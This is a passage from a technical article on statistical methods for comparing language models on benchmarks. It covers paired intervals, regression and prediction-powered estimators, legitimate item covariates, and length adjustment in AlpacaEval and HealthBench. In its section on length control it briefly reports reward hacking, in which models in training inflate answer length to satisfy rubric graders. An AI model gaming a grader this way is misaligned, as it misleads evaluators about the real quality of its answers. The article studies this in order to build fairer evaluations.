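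For a single model, they recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two right and two wrong answers. The Wilson interval differs clearly from the normal interval when scores are high. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts. The normal interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, reports that actually adding four pseudo-observations before using the normal formula works even better than the Wilson interval at the 95% level.

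For a paired comparison, the number of items on which the models disagree matters more than how close the scores are to 0% or 100%. Two models that each score 50% by getting the same items right have a paired standard error of zero. Models near the top of a benchmark tend to have few disagreements because they share most of their successes. Suppose models A and B agree on 396 of 400 items, and only A is right on the other four. The normal interval for A's lead runs from 0.02 to 1.98 percentage points, which just excludes zero. But if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

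The Bonett–Price interval handles such cases by adding one item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. It gives −0.2 to 2.2 points for the 400 items. If two models agree on every item of a 20-item benchmark, it gives −12.6 to 12.6 points. In the running example, with 96 disagreements, it gives 5.2 to 14.7 points, almost the same as the paired interval.

Bowyer and colleagues instead propose a Bayesian method for paired comparisons that models the correlation between the two models' scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested it against Bonett–Price and the ordinary bootstrap, on invented scores and on samples from real benchmarks. These are the coverage rates of nominal 95% intervals for paired scores of 0 or 1:

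| Method | Data | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Invented | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Bootstrap | Real | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Bayesian, paired | Invented | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Bayesian, paired | Real | 97.1% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | Invented | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Bonett–Price | Real | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

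The invented data deliberately include cases in which nearly every disagreement favours one model, so the real data are a better guide to ordinary practice. The paper recommends Bonett–Price because its coverage never fell below 90%, and reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This last result is evidence against the claim by Bowyer and colleagues that their alternatives do no worse than normal intervals on large benchmarks.

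Wang replies to Bowyer and colleagues that with 100 questions the normal approximation is noticeably wrong only in the tails. The simulations partly support this. When the models did not differ, an ordinary paired t-test on 0/1 scores gave false positives 2.8% of the time on the invented data and 4.2% on the real data, although the rate reached 9% in the worst case. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that normal and Bayesian intervals had similar coverage when the models were equally good, and that the normal intervals did worse as the gap between the models grew. A simple paired test is therefore safer for deciding whether two models differ than a normal interval is for estimating the size of a large difference.

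Graded scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, cause less difficulty. With only 15 items, paired t intervals covered the true difference 94.9% of the time on the invented data and 93.7% of the time on the real data.

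## When does an item covariate make a paired comparison more precise?

When two models have answered every item in the data, adjusting for difficulty leaves the estimated lead unchanged. Adjustment can improve the estimate if the evaluator knows the difficulty of many more items than the models have answered. Suppose the evaluator gives both models a random sample from a large pool of items whose difficulty is recorded. The sample will usually contain slightly too many or too few hard items, and the evaluator can measure the imbalance by comparing the sample with the pool.

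Evaluators have two common reasons to score only part of a pool. Running the models may be expensive. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites a cost of $9,337 for a single evaluation on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Or running the models may be cheap, but people have to grade the answers and the budget covers only some of the grading. In that case, an automatic grader's scores for all the answers can serve as the covariate.

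### Correcting the sample towards the pool

Suppose a pool contains 4,000 items, half easy and half hard, and the evaluator gives the same random 400 to both models. The regression estimator of A's lead over the whole pool is

adjusted lead = mean of D in the sample + slope × (pool mean of covariate − sample mean of covariate)

The slope comes from regressing D on the covariate among the sampled items. This is Watson's calculation for leaves, with D in place of leaf area.

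In the running example the slope is 16 points. If 220 of the 400 sampled items are hard and the models keep their usual success rates, A's lead in the sample is 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 18 = 10.8 points. Hard items make up 55% of the sample but only 50% of the pool, so the adjusted lead is 10.8 + 16 × (0.50 − 0.55) = 10.0 points. The regression intercept equals this adjusted lead if the analyst centres the covariate on the pool mean instead of the sample mean.

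Both models answer every item, so there is no random assignment of items to models. The proof that adjustment doesn't reduce precision in large samples relies instead on the random draw of items from the pool. That draw makes the gap between the covariate's sample mean and its pool mean zero on average, so in large samples the correction can remove variance without adding bias.

### The variance for the pool and for new items

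To find the variance, fit a straight line for D on the covariate over the whole pool, and call what is left over on each item its residual. The residuals average zero over the pool. If the evaluator knew the slope of this line, the correction would remove the line's entire contribution to the error:

adjusted lead − true lead over the pool = mean residual in the sample

The residuals have variance (1 − R²) × Var(D), where R² is the R-squared of the difference. Let n be the number of sampled items and N the number in the pool. Sampling without replacement multiplies the variance of a mean by 1 − n/N, because a sample that includes most of the pool leaves little to chance. If the models answer deterministically and the pool is the fixed set of interest, then

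Var(adjusted lead, fixed pool) = (1 − n/N) × (1 − R²) × Var(D) / n

In practice the slope is an estimate too, but this adds negligible error in large samples, as with the Lin estimator. If the answers are partly random, the variance also includes a term for answer noise, equal to the variance of the noise in D divided by N.

For the item-population target, the pool is itself a random sample of items. Its true lead differs from the population's by an error with variance Var(D)/N. Adding this to the formula above and collecting terms gives

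Var(adjusted lead, item population) = (1 − R²) × Var(D) / n + R² × Var(D) / N

The second part is the slope-difference term again, now divided by N instead of n because the evaluator knows the covariate for the whole pool, not just the n items in the benchmark. If the sample is the whole pool, N equals n, the two parts add up to Var(D)/n, and adjustment does not improve precision. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an equivalent result, in which adjustment reduces the variance by R² times the share of the pool that remains unscored.

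The table shows standard errors in points for 400 sampled items and deterministic answers. It compares no adjustment with adjustment for the difficulty label, whose R² is 2.8%, and for an imaginary covariate with an R² of 30%:

| Items in the pool | Fixed pool: no covariate | Fixed pool: R² = 2.8% | Fixed pool: R² = 30% | New items: no covariate | New items: R² = 2.8% | New items: R² = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
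| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 800 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 2.21 |
| 4,000 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 2.37 | 2.05 |
| Unlimited | 2.40 | 2.36 | 2.01 | 2.40 | 2.36 | 2.01 |

The 2.36 points in the bottom row is the same robust standard error that was too small for new items when the evaluator had only the 400 items. It is correct with an unlimited pool because the evaluator then knows the true share of hard items.

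### An old estimator with a new name

Machine-learning researchers use the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The covariate is a machine's prediction of the outcome, such as an automatic grader's guess at a human grade:

PPI estimate = mean prediction in the pool + mean of (outcome − prediction) in the sample

The second part corrects the predictions for their average error. Rearranging the formula gives the sample's mean outcome, plus the pool's mean prediction, minus the sample's mean prediction. This is the regression estimator with its slope fixed at one.

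Reagan Mozer points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have had this formula since 1976, when Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published it as the difference estimator. PPI++, a later version of PPI, multiplies the gap by a number chosen to minimize the variance. For an average, that number is Cov(outcome, prediction)/Var(prediction), the least-squares slope, so PPI++ is the same as survey sampling's generalized regression estimator (GREG). Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, credit Fogliato and colleagues (2024) with noticing the link between GREG and PPI. They add that GREG accepts any covariate, whereas PPI++ is meant for a prediction on the same scale as the outcome.

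The two traditions usually have different targets in mind. Survey statisticians treat the pool as fixed, and PPI researchers treat it as a sample from a larger population. The variance formulas differ accordingly, and it is easy to mix them up. For new items, when the scored sample is part of the pool, the variance of the PPI estimate is

Var(outcome − prediction) × (1/n − 1/N) + Var(outcome) / N

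Mozer's paper uses the variance of the predictions in the last term, which is correct only if the predictions and outcomes have equal variance. The case where n equals N shows the error, because every item then has a real score and the estimate is the plain mean, whose variance cannot depend on the predictions.

The survey view also shows that correcting two groups by the same average error leaves any bias in their difference unchanged. Suppose an automatic grader overrates A's answers by 2 points and B's by 6, so that A's true lead of 10 points looks like 6. If an analyst subtracts the average error of 4 points from both models' scores, the lead is still 6, however many human grades the analyst collects. Mozer's remedy is to correct each group by its own average error. Working with paired differences does this automatically, because the analyst compares the human difference on each item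 with the grader's difference and finds the full 4-point error in A's lead.

### Why the slope should be fitted

Subtracting the covariate x from D with a slope of one changes the variance by Var(x) − 2Cov(D, x), which follows from the parabola in the proof of the guarantee. Fixing the slope at one therefore loses precision whenever the least-squares slope is below one half. A covariate uncorrelated with D adds its whole variance. Treating the easy/hard label as a prediction of D, with a slope of one instead of the fitted 0.16, would raise the variance from 0.23 to 0.40. The fitted slope lowers it to 0.2236.

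Fitting the slope limits the harm from a useless covariate because the slope comes out close to zero, so the correction almost disappears. The slope won't be exactly zero, and this small error in the slope raises the variance by a fraction of about 1/n, which is 0.25% with 400 items and about 4% with 30.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the difference on real benchmark results. They took 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of open models' answers, and estimated the accuracy of one model, Microsoft's phi-4, on each of 34 types of task. Each sample contained 10% of the questions, or about 27 per task type, and they repeated the exercise 100 times. Because phi-4's answers to all the questions were on record, they could compare every estimate with the truth. These are the typical errors, as root mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

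| Covariate | Correlation with phi-4's results | No covariate | Slope of one (PPI) | Fitted slope (GREG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of a mathematics model | 0.31 | 0.082 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| Answer of a small general model | 0.33 | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Share of earlier models that were right | 0.61 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

The two weak covariates made PPI clearly less precise than no adjustment. An earlier model's answer is either right or wrong, like phi-4's, and if the two have equal variance, the least-squares slope equals their correlation. PPI fixes the slope at one, so it then loses precision whenever the correlation is below 0.5. GREG fitted a slope of about a third for these covariates and did not reduce precision. For historical difficulty, the fitted slope was close to one, so the two methods gave similar results.

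Adjusting for historical difficulty reduced the standard error by about 10%, which is a 19% reduction in variance. With a correlation of 0.61, we would expect a 37% reduction, since 0.61² = 0.37. The actual reduction was probably smaller because some of that correlation reflects differences between task types. Kawano and colleagues drew a fixed number of questions from each type, so the sampling had already removed those differences before the regression.

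Smoothing, which pulls each task type's estimate towards what the other types and the covariate predict, gave larger gains and brought the error down to 0.059. But it helps mainly when each task type has few questions, and it would help less in estimating one model's overall lead across the whole benchmark.

### What is left after subtraction

Pairing also removes variation before the regression begins, and it removes much of what difficulty could have explained. In the running example:

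| | Variance | Part that difficulty explains | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 12% |
| B's score | 0.2275 | 0.0529 | 23% |
| Paired difference | 0.2300 | 0.0064 | 2.8% |

Difficulty contributes 0.0225 to the variance of A's scores, 0.0529 to the variance of B's scores, and 0.0345 to their covariance. The variance of the difference in scores is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so difficulty contributes 0.0225 + 0.0529 − 0.0690 = 0.0064 to it. This remainder exists because hard items lower B's scores more than A's, and it is the only part of the variance that a regression on difficulty can explain.

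If the item pool were unlimited, an evaluator who adjusted for difficulty could estimate B's score as precisely with 307 items as with 400 items without the adjustment. The same adjustment would reduce the number of items needed to estimate A's lead over B by only 11.

If two models' scores have equal variance, a short formula gives the R-squared of the difference:

R² = (r_A − r_B)² / [2 × (1 − ρ)]

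Here r_A and r_B are the correlations of the covariate with each model's scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. A covariate that predicts both models' scores equally well explains none of the difference between them, even if it predicts both strongly.

Phi-4's results have a correlation of 0.61 with historical difficulty. A ρ of 0.45 is realistic, since *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between the models it tested on multiple-choice questions. With these values, the R-squared of the difference would be 1.1% if the second model's results had a correlation of 0.50 with difficulty, and 8.7% if the correlation were 0.30. It would reach the 37% for phi-4 alone only if the second model's successes were practically unrelated to difficulty.

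Real grading data show the same pattern. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) supplemented human grades with automatic metrics and found that the metrics usually correlated less with the difference between two systems' human grades than with either system's grades. Pairing still gave the lower estimated variance, but using the metrics reduced its advantage because pairing had already removed some of the variance they could explain.

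A covariate with a small R-squared adds little precision in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing the number of items in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap reliably. With the example's variance, detecting a 4-point lead at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 1,128 items, so 400 items are 35% of the number needed. Adjusting for difficulty with an unlimited pool raises this percentage to 36%.

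### Covariates that predict disagreement

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding systems, describes what remains after subtracting one system's score from the other's on each item as disagreement between the systems. To make a paired comparison more precise, a covariate has to predict this disagreement, but it need not predict either model's score well. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* notes that the correlation with the difference can be high even when the correlations with the separate outcomes are only moderate.

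Suppose half the items contain a diagram. Model A scores 85% on those and 65% on the rest, while model B scores 55% and 75%. The overall scores are still 75% and 65%. The diagram label explains about 5% of the variance of A's scores and 4% of B's. But A leads by 30 points on items with diagrams and trails by 10 on the others, so if the variance of D is still 0.23, the label explains 17% of that variance. By adjusting for the label, an evaluator with a large labelled pool could then match the precision of 400 items with about 330.

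Answer noise limits this gain by limiting the R-squared of the difference. In the case from Wang's measurements where that limit was 0.2, even a perfect item covariate could reduce the number of items needed by at most a fifth.

### Large gains for single scores

Some of the largest reported savings are for estimating one model's score, and we should not expect them to carry over to the difference between two models' scores. Wu and colleagues compiled results from more than 4,400 models on over 21,500 questions, which Kawano and colleagues later used. The method of Wu and colleagues learns from these results which questions models tend to get right or wrong together, predicts how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly, and updates the predictions as answers come in. It also chooses the next question, favouring those with uncertain outcomes and those that reveal most about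 the model. A correction like PPI's, weighted by each question's chance of selection, keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

This approach estimated one model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions as precisely as simple random sampling did, with as little as a fifth as many questions. Part of that gain comes from how the questions were chosen, so it doesn't imply an R-squared of 80%. To compare two models this way, an evaluator would need to concentrate on questions where the difference between their scores is hard to predict, which may not be the questions where either model's score is hard to predict.

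Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, use earlier results to choose a better sample instead of correcting a random one. They run five inexpensive "probe" models on a pool of items four times as large as the sample they want, or on the whole benchmark if it is smaller. They then draw 128 random samples from the pool and keep the one where the probes' average scores are closest to their averages over the pool. Across 44 text benchmarks, this reduced the average error in a model's score from 2.11 points to 1.73 when they kept a fifth of the items.

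The paper's theory suggests that this gain would be much smaller when comparing two models. It attributes the method's advantage to how well the probes predict the "common shift", the average error across all the models' scores when a sample is unusually easy or hard. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes that shift. Matching the probes could still help if the two models' scores depended on the matched properties to different degrees, but the paper's main results measure errors in single scores.

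### Human preferences between two answers

The best direct evidence on comparisons comes from Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*. They estimated how often people prefer one model's answer to another's, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Doubling this score and subtracting 1 puts it on the scale of D, from −1 to +1. An automatic judge compared the two answers to every prompt, people compared the answers to a random subset of prompts, and the regression estimator combined the two sets of judgements. They call this a control variates method, as the same correction is known in computer simulation.

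The saving in human labels equals the squared correlation between the human and automatic preferences, provided that the judge's average over all the prompts is known. Zhou and colleagues measured it for pairs of models with at least 100 human labels in two public datasets:

| Automatic judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, further trained | 17.1% | 10.9% |
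| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, further trained | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The further training used people's preferences between answers from models other than the one under evaluation. Across repeated resamples of the human labels, the errors fell by almost exactly the predicted amount. An evaluator can therefore use a small pilot to estimate the saving before paying for the remaining labels. The judges could not replace people, since even GPT-4's preferences alone gave win rates with a large bias.

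These savings are several times the 2.8% in the running example, which is also a comparison. The judge sees both answers, so its preference can reflect a mistake that only one model made. An item's difficulty can't reflect such a mistake because it is the same for both models. The savings from using a judge still vary widely between judges and tasks. In a similar study of human preferences, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between the human labels and GPT-5.2's, which corresponds to a saving of about 3%.

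### Signals about a single answer

*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a covariate that does not require a larger pool. The model under evaluation answers a problem and also judges which of two other models' solutions to it is better. A second language model predicts from this judgement whether the first model's answer is right. The evaluator subtracts that prediction from the score and adds back the average prediction over ten further judgements on the same problem.

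This correction averages zero for any given problem, so it can remove answer noise but not the noise from the choice of problems. The paper proves that the method gains precision only if the judgement carries information about the answer beyond what the problem provides, so the problem's difficulty would add nothing here. A signal that removed answer noise would be useful for comparing models, because pairing does not remove that noise.

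Dong and colleagues tested the method by estimating each model's accuracy separately and then ranking the models. On 50 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the average error for ten models fell from 5.2 points to 2.3 in one version of the test. On 15 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the estimates improved for eight models and got worse for two.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory. If the model answers and judges in separate calls, the random variation in the two calls is independent for a given problem, so the condition for a gain in precision fails. A shared ability at the problem doesn't correlate that variation, so using the same model for both calls doesn't meet the condition, contrary to the paper's argument.

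A second test on the same GPQA questions raises the same doubt. For four of five models, one answer with 11 judgements came closer to the full-benchmark score than an average of 12 answers. Averaging 12 answers removes eleven twelfths of the answer noise, which leaves the correction little to remove. Most of the remaining error must come from the choice of 50 questions, and the correction cannot reduce that error on average. All the models in each table also answered the same small set of questions, so their improvements are not independent confirmations. Repeating the test over many random draws, as Kawano and colleagues did, would show whether the gain is real.

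## Which measures of an item may be used as covariates?

A covariate is legitimate for comparing two models if its value on an item would be the same whichever model answered. The share of students who fail a question passes this test. The length of a model's answer doesn't. The reason lies in the formula for the adjusted estimate. When both models answer every item, a regression with a common slope gives

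adjusted lead = average of D − slope × (A's mean covariate − B's mean covariate)

The second part is zero when the covariate is a property of the item. If the models influence the covariate, the second part is usually not zero, and a larger benchmark doesn't shrink it. Trial statisticians likewise adjust only for what they measured before treatment. The analyst also can't calculate the covariate from the scores under comparison, even if the result is one number per item.

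| Covariate | Legitimate? | What it predicts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pass rate | Yes | Both models' scores, moderately well | Few benchmarks have it |
| Earlier models' pass rate | Yes, if neither compared model contributed | Both models' scores, often well | Most of this cancels in D |
| Subject | Yes | Some of both scores | Too coarse |
| Length of the question | Yes, in the same units for both models | Some of both scores | Usually weak |
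| Difficulty rated by a language model | Yes, if the rater sees no scored answers | Unknown until tested | Ratings may be poor |
| Difficulty estimated from the two compared models | No | The scores it came from | False precision |
| Answer length | Only for a question about equal lengths | Scores, often strongly | Changes the question |

### How well difficulty measures predict scores

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares several of these measures on mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. For 339 problems, the researchers had error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. They averaged each problem's accuracy over all the models, then checked how much of the variation in that average each measure explained. When the models gave only a final answer, the human error rate explained 27% and the examiners' point values 15%. When the models could reason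 at length, these shares fell to 18% and 5%.

A second regression used five measures at once and explained 44% of the variation without reasoning and 42% with it. Removing one measure at a time reveals what the others cannot replace:

| Measure removed | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | 8.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Exam track or subject | 5.4 points | 4.7 points |
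| Length of the question | 3.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Examiners' points | 2.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Presence of a figure | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

When models reason, the contribution of question length more than doubles according to Park and colleagues' figures, although they write that only the human error rate contributes more.

All these percentages describe accuracy averaged over many models, which removes most of the answer noise and each model's peculiarities. A single model's scores are harder to predict, and the difference between two models is harder still. With reasoning, each extra percentage point of human error was associated with 0.84 points more error for Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.63 points more for HCX-Seed-Omni-8B, both small models. If human error rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between these slopes adds 0.21² × 0.25² = 0.0028 to the variance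 of D. If that variance is 0.23, as in the running example, the human error rate would explain about 1% of it. The human error rate would explain almost none of the variance when comparing Qwen3-VL-4B with a smaller model from the same family, which has a slope of 0.88.

Human pass rates also have practical limits. Of the 339 problems, 203 were multiple-choice questions in the original exam, while the models had to write short answers. That mismatch can weaken the prediction, but it doesn't bias the adjustment if the evaluator draws the items at random. A bigger obstacle is that 325 of the 664 problems in the full collection have no published error rate, so an evaluator couldn't calculate the pool mean that the regression estimator requires.

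Earlier models' results are easier to get, and they correlated at 0.61 with phi-4's scores in the study by Kawano and colleagues. A more promising covariate for a comparison might be the *difference* between the results of two predecessors, one from each developer, because it could predict where the new models will disagree. It is legitimate because the predecessors' answers were recorded before either new model answered any items.

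Question length in characters is the same for both models, but length in tokens, the units in which a model reads text, differs if the two models split text differently. Difficulty ratings from a language model may be used if the rater sees only the question and both models' rows get the same rating. The rater could even be one of the compared models. If each model instead reports its own confidence, the covariate differs between the models and may not be used. Park and colleagues did not test a language model's difficulty ratings, so an evaluator would have to check whether they predict earlier models' results.

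### Difficulty from the compared models' own scores

Suppose an analyst has no difficulty labels and calls an item hard if model A got it wrong. In the running example, A's score, added as a covariate to the regression of D, explains 21% of the variance. The estimated lead stays at 10 points, and the reported standard error falls from 2.40 to 2.13. If the analyst adds B's score as well, the two covariates explain D perfectly and the reported standard error falls to zero. Neither reduction in the standard error reflects new information about the models.

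In a split design, calculating difficulty from the answers being compared distorts the estimate itself. Each item has only one answer, so its calculated difficulty can only record whether that answer was wrong. This predicts the score exactly in both groups, so adjusting for it removes the whole difference in means, and the adjusted lead is zero whatever the true difference between the models.

Park and colleagues found a milder version of the same circularity. Disagreement among the models they tested explained 79% of the variation in accuracy when the models answered without reasoning and 77% when they answered with it, far more than any measure in the table. But if a share p of models gets an item right, the disagreement is roughly p × (1 − p), which is a function of accuracy. When they measured disagreement in one reasoning condition and accuracy in the other, disagreement explained between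 47% and 60% of the variation.

### Answer length

A model that writes longer answers may score higher because they contain more, or because the grader likes long answers. An analyst who wants to remove the second effect might fit

score = constant + effect × model + slope × answer length + error

The estimated effect in the formula above is the average of D, minus the slope times the difference in average length. If each model has its own slope, the average of the two slopes replaces the common slope.

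Adjusting for answer length can shift scores by more than the gap between two models and reverse their order. HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, has a length adjustment that subtracts a fixed amount for each character beyond 2,000 and credits shorter answers at the same rate. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to HealthBench Hard at 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol about 1,700. The adjusted scores are 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol. Without the adjustment, they would be about 41.7 and 38.9, so KMed-31B would lead by about 3 points instead of trailing by about 16.

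Both results are correct. The first compares the answers the models gave, while the second compares scores that count brevity as part of quality. Because the rate was fixed in advance, the analyst can adjust each answer's score, subtract one model's score from the other's on each item, and use the ordinary paired standard error.

An estimated slope is harder to interpret. In Park and colleagues' data, reasoning models wrote about 102 more tokens for each extra point of human error, so harder problems tend to get longer answers. A regression of accuracy on length across items could then give a negative slope, and adjusting with that slope would favor whichever model writes more. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by asking each model to answer at several levels of verbosity and estimating the slope from those conditions.

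### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known deliberate use is in AlpacaEval, which gives a model and a baseline model the same 805 instructions and has a GPT-4 judge compare the answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as a mediator, something that the model affects and that in turn affects the judge. Their logistic regression is

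log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The length term depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, scaled so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the instructions with this term set to zero. The instruction term, included to improve precision, measures how hard each instruction is for the baseline. With a fixed set of instructions, it can help only by separating the effect of length from that of difficulty.

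The argument for length control is that the uncontrolled score was easy to manipulate. GPT-4's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Length control narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the p-value for that improvement was 0.07. Models in training also exploit graders that reward length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and longer answers satisfied more of the grader's criteria.

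The argument against it is that length often carries information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had people judge GPT-4's answers under three prompts, first against the usual baseline answers and then against new ones of similar length to the answer under test:

| GPT-4's prompt | People, usual baseline | Automatic, uncontrolled | Automatic, length-controlled | People, length-matched baseline |
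|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| "Quality enhancement" | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The last column comes closer than the first to the question that Dubois and colleagues ask. The length-controlled rates differ from it by 6, 2 and 10 points, and the uncontrolled rates by 14, 10 and 11. Length control therefore gave more accurate estimates, though an error of 10 points is still large. Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable because the length-controlled rates differ from the first column by 24, 7 and 17 points. But the people whose votes are in that column saw answers of different lengths, so their votes measure preference without control for length.

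Developers can also tailor a model's answers to a length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and kept only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the poor results to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the win rate to 12.2%. The developers of *MDIA* (2026), a medical question-answering system, responded to HealthBench's length adjustment by instructing the system to write less, which cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. In their data, answers below 2,000 characters had the lowest content scores.

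### Assigning the length instead

An evaluator can measure the effect of answer length by varying it directly. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, studied a model trained to write in a shorter, plainer style. It gave required financial warnings about 22 percentage points less often than the original model. When Han added the logarithm of answer length to the regression, the difference changed sign. Han discarded that result because the training had changed the length, and instead told both models how long their answers should be. The gap was 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and Han detected none at 100 and 200 characters. Length alone can therefore reproduce most of the original gap, although Han doesn't conclude that length was the mechanism.

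Comparing only answers of similar length selects items by what the models did, and it can leave few items. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical models, four of the comparisons had similar-length answers on only 6 to 50 of 516 questions.

The same problem arises when an analyst keeps only the items that a model answered. Han gave models ambiguous questions for which "unknown" was the right answer. After safety training, the share of stereotyped replies fell from 17% to 7% among all the questions, but rose from 86% to 93% among the questions a model answered. The training had mostly taught the model to decline, and the few questions it still answered were ones it had already answered with stereotypes.

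### Training logs as covariates

In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) tries to use a covariate that the models affect, without letting it change the estimate. Huang trained three image classifiers on each of three datasets, 50 times per combination, for a total of 450 runs. The runs differed in their random starting points and the order of the data, so the final accuracy varied. The unit is a training run rather than an item, and the target is the difference in average accuracy over infinitely many training runs.

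The main covariate was the validation loss, a measure of error on held-out images, a third of the way through training. Two models can differ in early loss because one of them learns better, so a regression that pools them could remove part of the real difference. Huang therefore adjusts each model separately:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy − slope × (early loss − that model's mean early loss)

The corrections average zero within each model, so they can't change the difference in means between models. Huang keeps the raw difference in means as the estimate and calculates its standard error from the adjusted accuracies, which vary less. With 50 runs per model, the intervals narrowed by 1.9% to 8.8% for eight of nine model pairs, but with 10 runs they widened for all nine.

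The separate adjustment does protect the estimate, but the smaller standard error doesn't belong to it. The raw difference is the same number whether or not anyone looks at the logs, so its variance is the same too. If we knew a model's true mean early loss, μ, we could write

raw mean = mean adjusted for μ + slope × (sample mean early loss − μ)

Huang's standard error covers only the first part. It omits the second, the chance variation from drawing runs with unusually good or bad starts, which remains in the raw mean. Leaving out the slope-difference term is the same mistake. An interval that is 8.8% too narrow contains the true value about 92.6% of the time instead of 95%. The best adjustment for a single model reduced the variance by 34%, which Huang equates to having about 76 runs instead of 50. If an analyst used variances reduced that much for both models but kept the raw difference,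 coverage would fall to about 89%.

The logs could improve precision if the covariate mean were estimated from additional runs. A researcher might start 500 runs, stop 450 of them after a third of the training, and use all 500 to estimate the mean early loss. This is the regression estimator with a pool, and it would change both the estimated difference and its standard error.

### Why the checks looked reassuring

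Huang tested the intervals by drawing subsets of 10 to 50 runs, without replacement, from the 50 available and checking how often the interval contained the 50-run mean. Coverage never fell below 95%, but the test had almost no chance of failing. Because the subsets come from a fixed pool of 50 runs, the variance of a subset's mean around the 50-run mean is multiplied by 1 − n/50, where n is the size of the subset. The adjusted interval is therefore too narrow in this test only if the adjustment removes more than n/50 of the variance. The smallest subsets had 10 runs, so n/50 was at least 20%, and early loss never removed more than 17.8%.

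On one dataset, the coverage of the *unadjusted* intervals rose from about 97% with subsets of 10 runs to 99.7% or more with 30, and to 100% with all 50, where the subset mean and the target are identical. Huang attributes the excess coverage in small subsets to a conservative multiplier from the t distribution, but that would make the excess shrink as the subsets grow.

In a second, more informative test, Huang split the 50 runs of one model at random into two groups of 25 and tested for a difference where none existed. The adjusted intervals found one 5.2% of the time on average, compared with 4.9% for the raw intervals. The rate varied across the nine combinations, because in four of them early loss predicted so poorly that the adjustment made the standard error larger. In one combination the false-positive rate was 7.1%. Early loss reduced the variance there by 13.6%, and understating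 the variance by that much should produce a rate of about 6.8%. The match is only suggestive, because two other combinations with similar reductions should also have had raised rates, and Huang reports only one.

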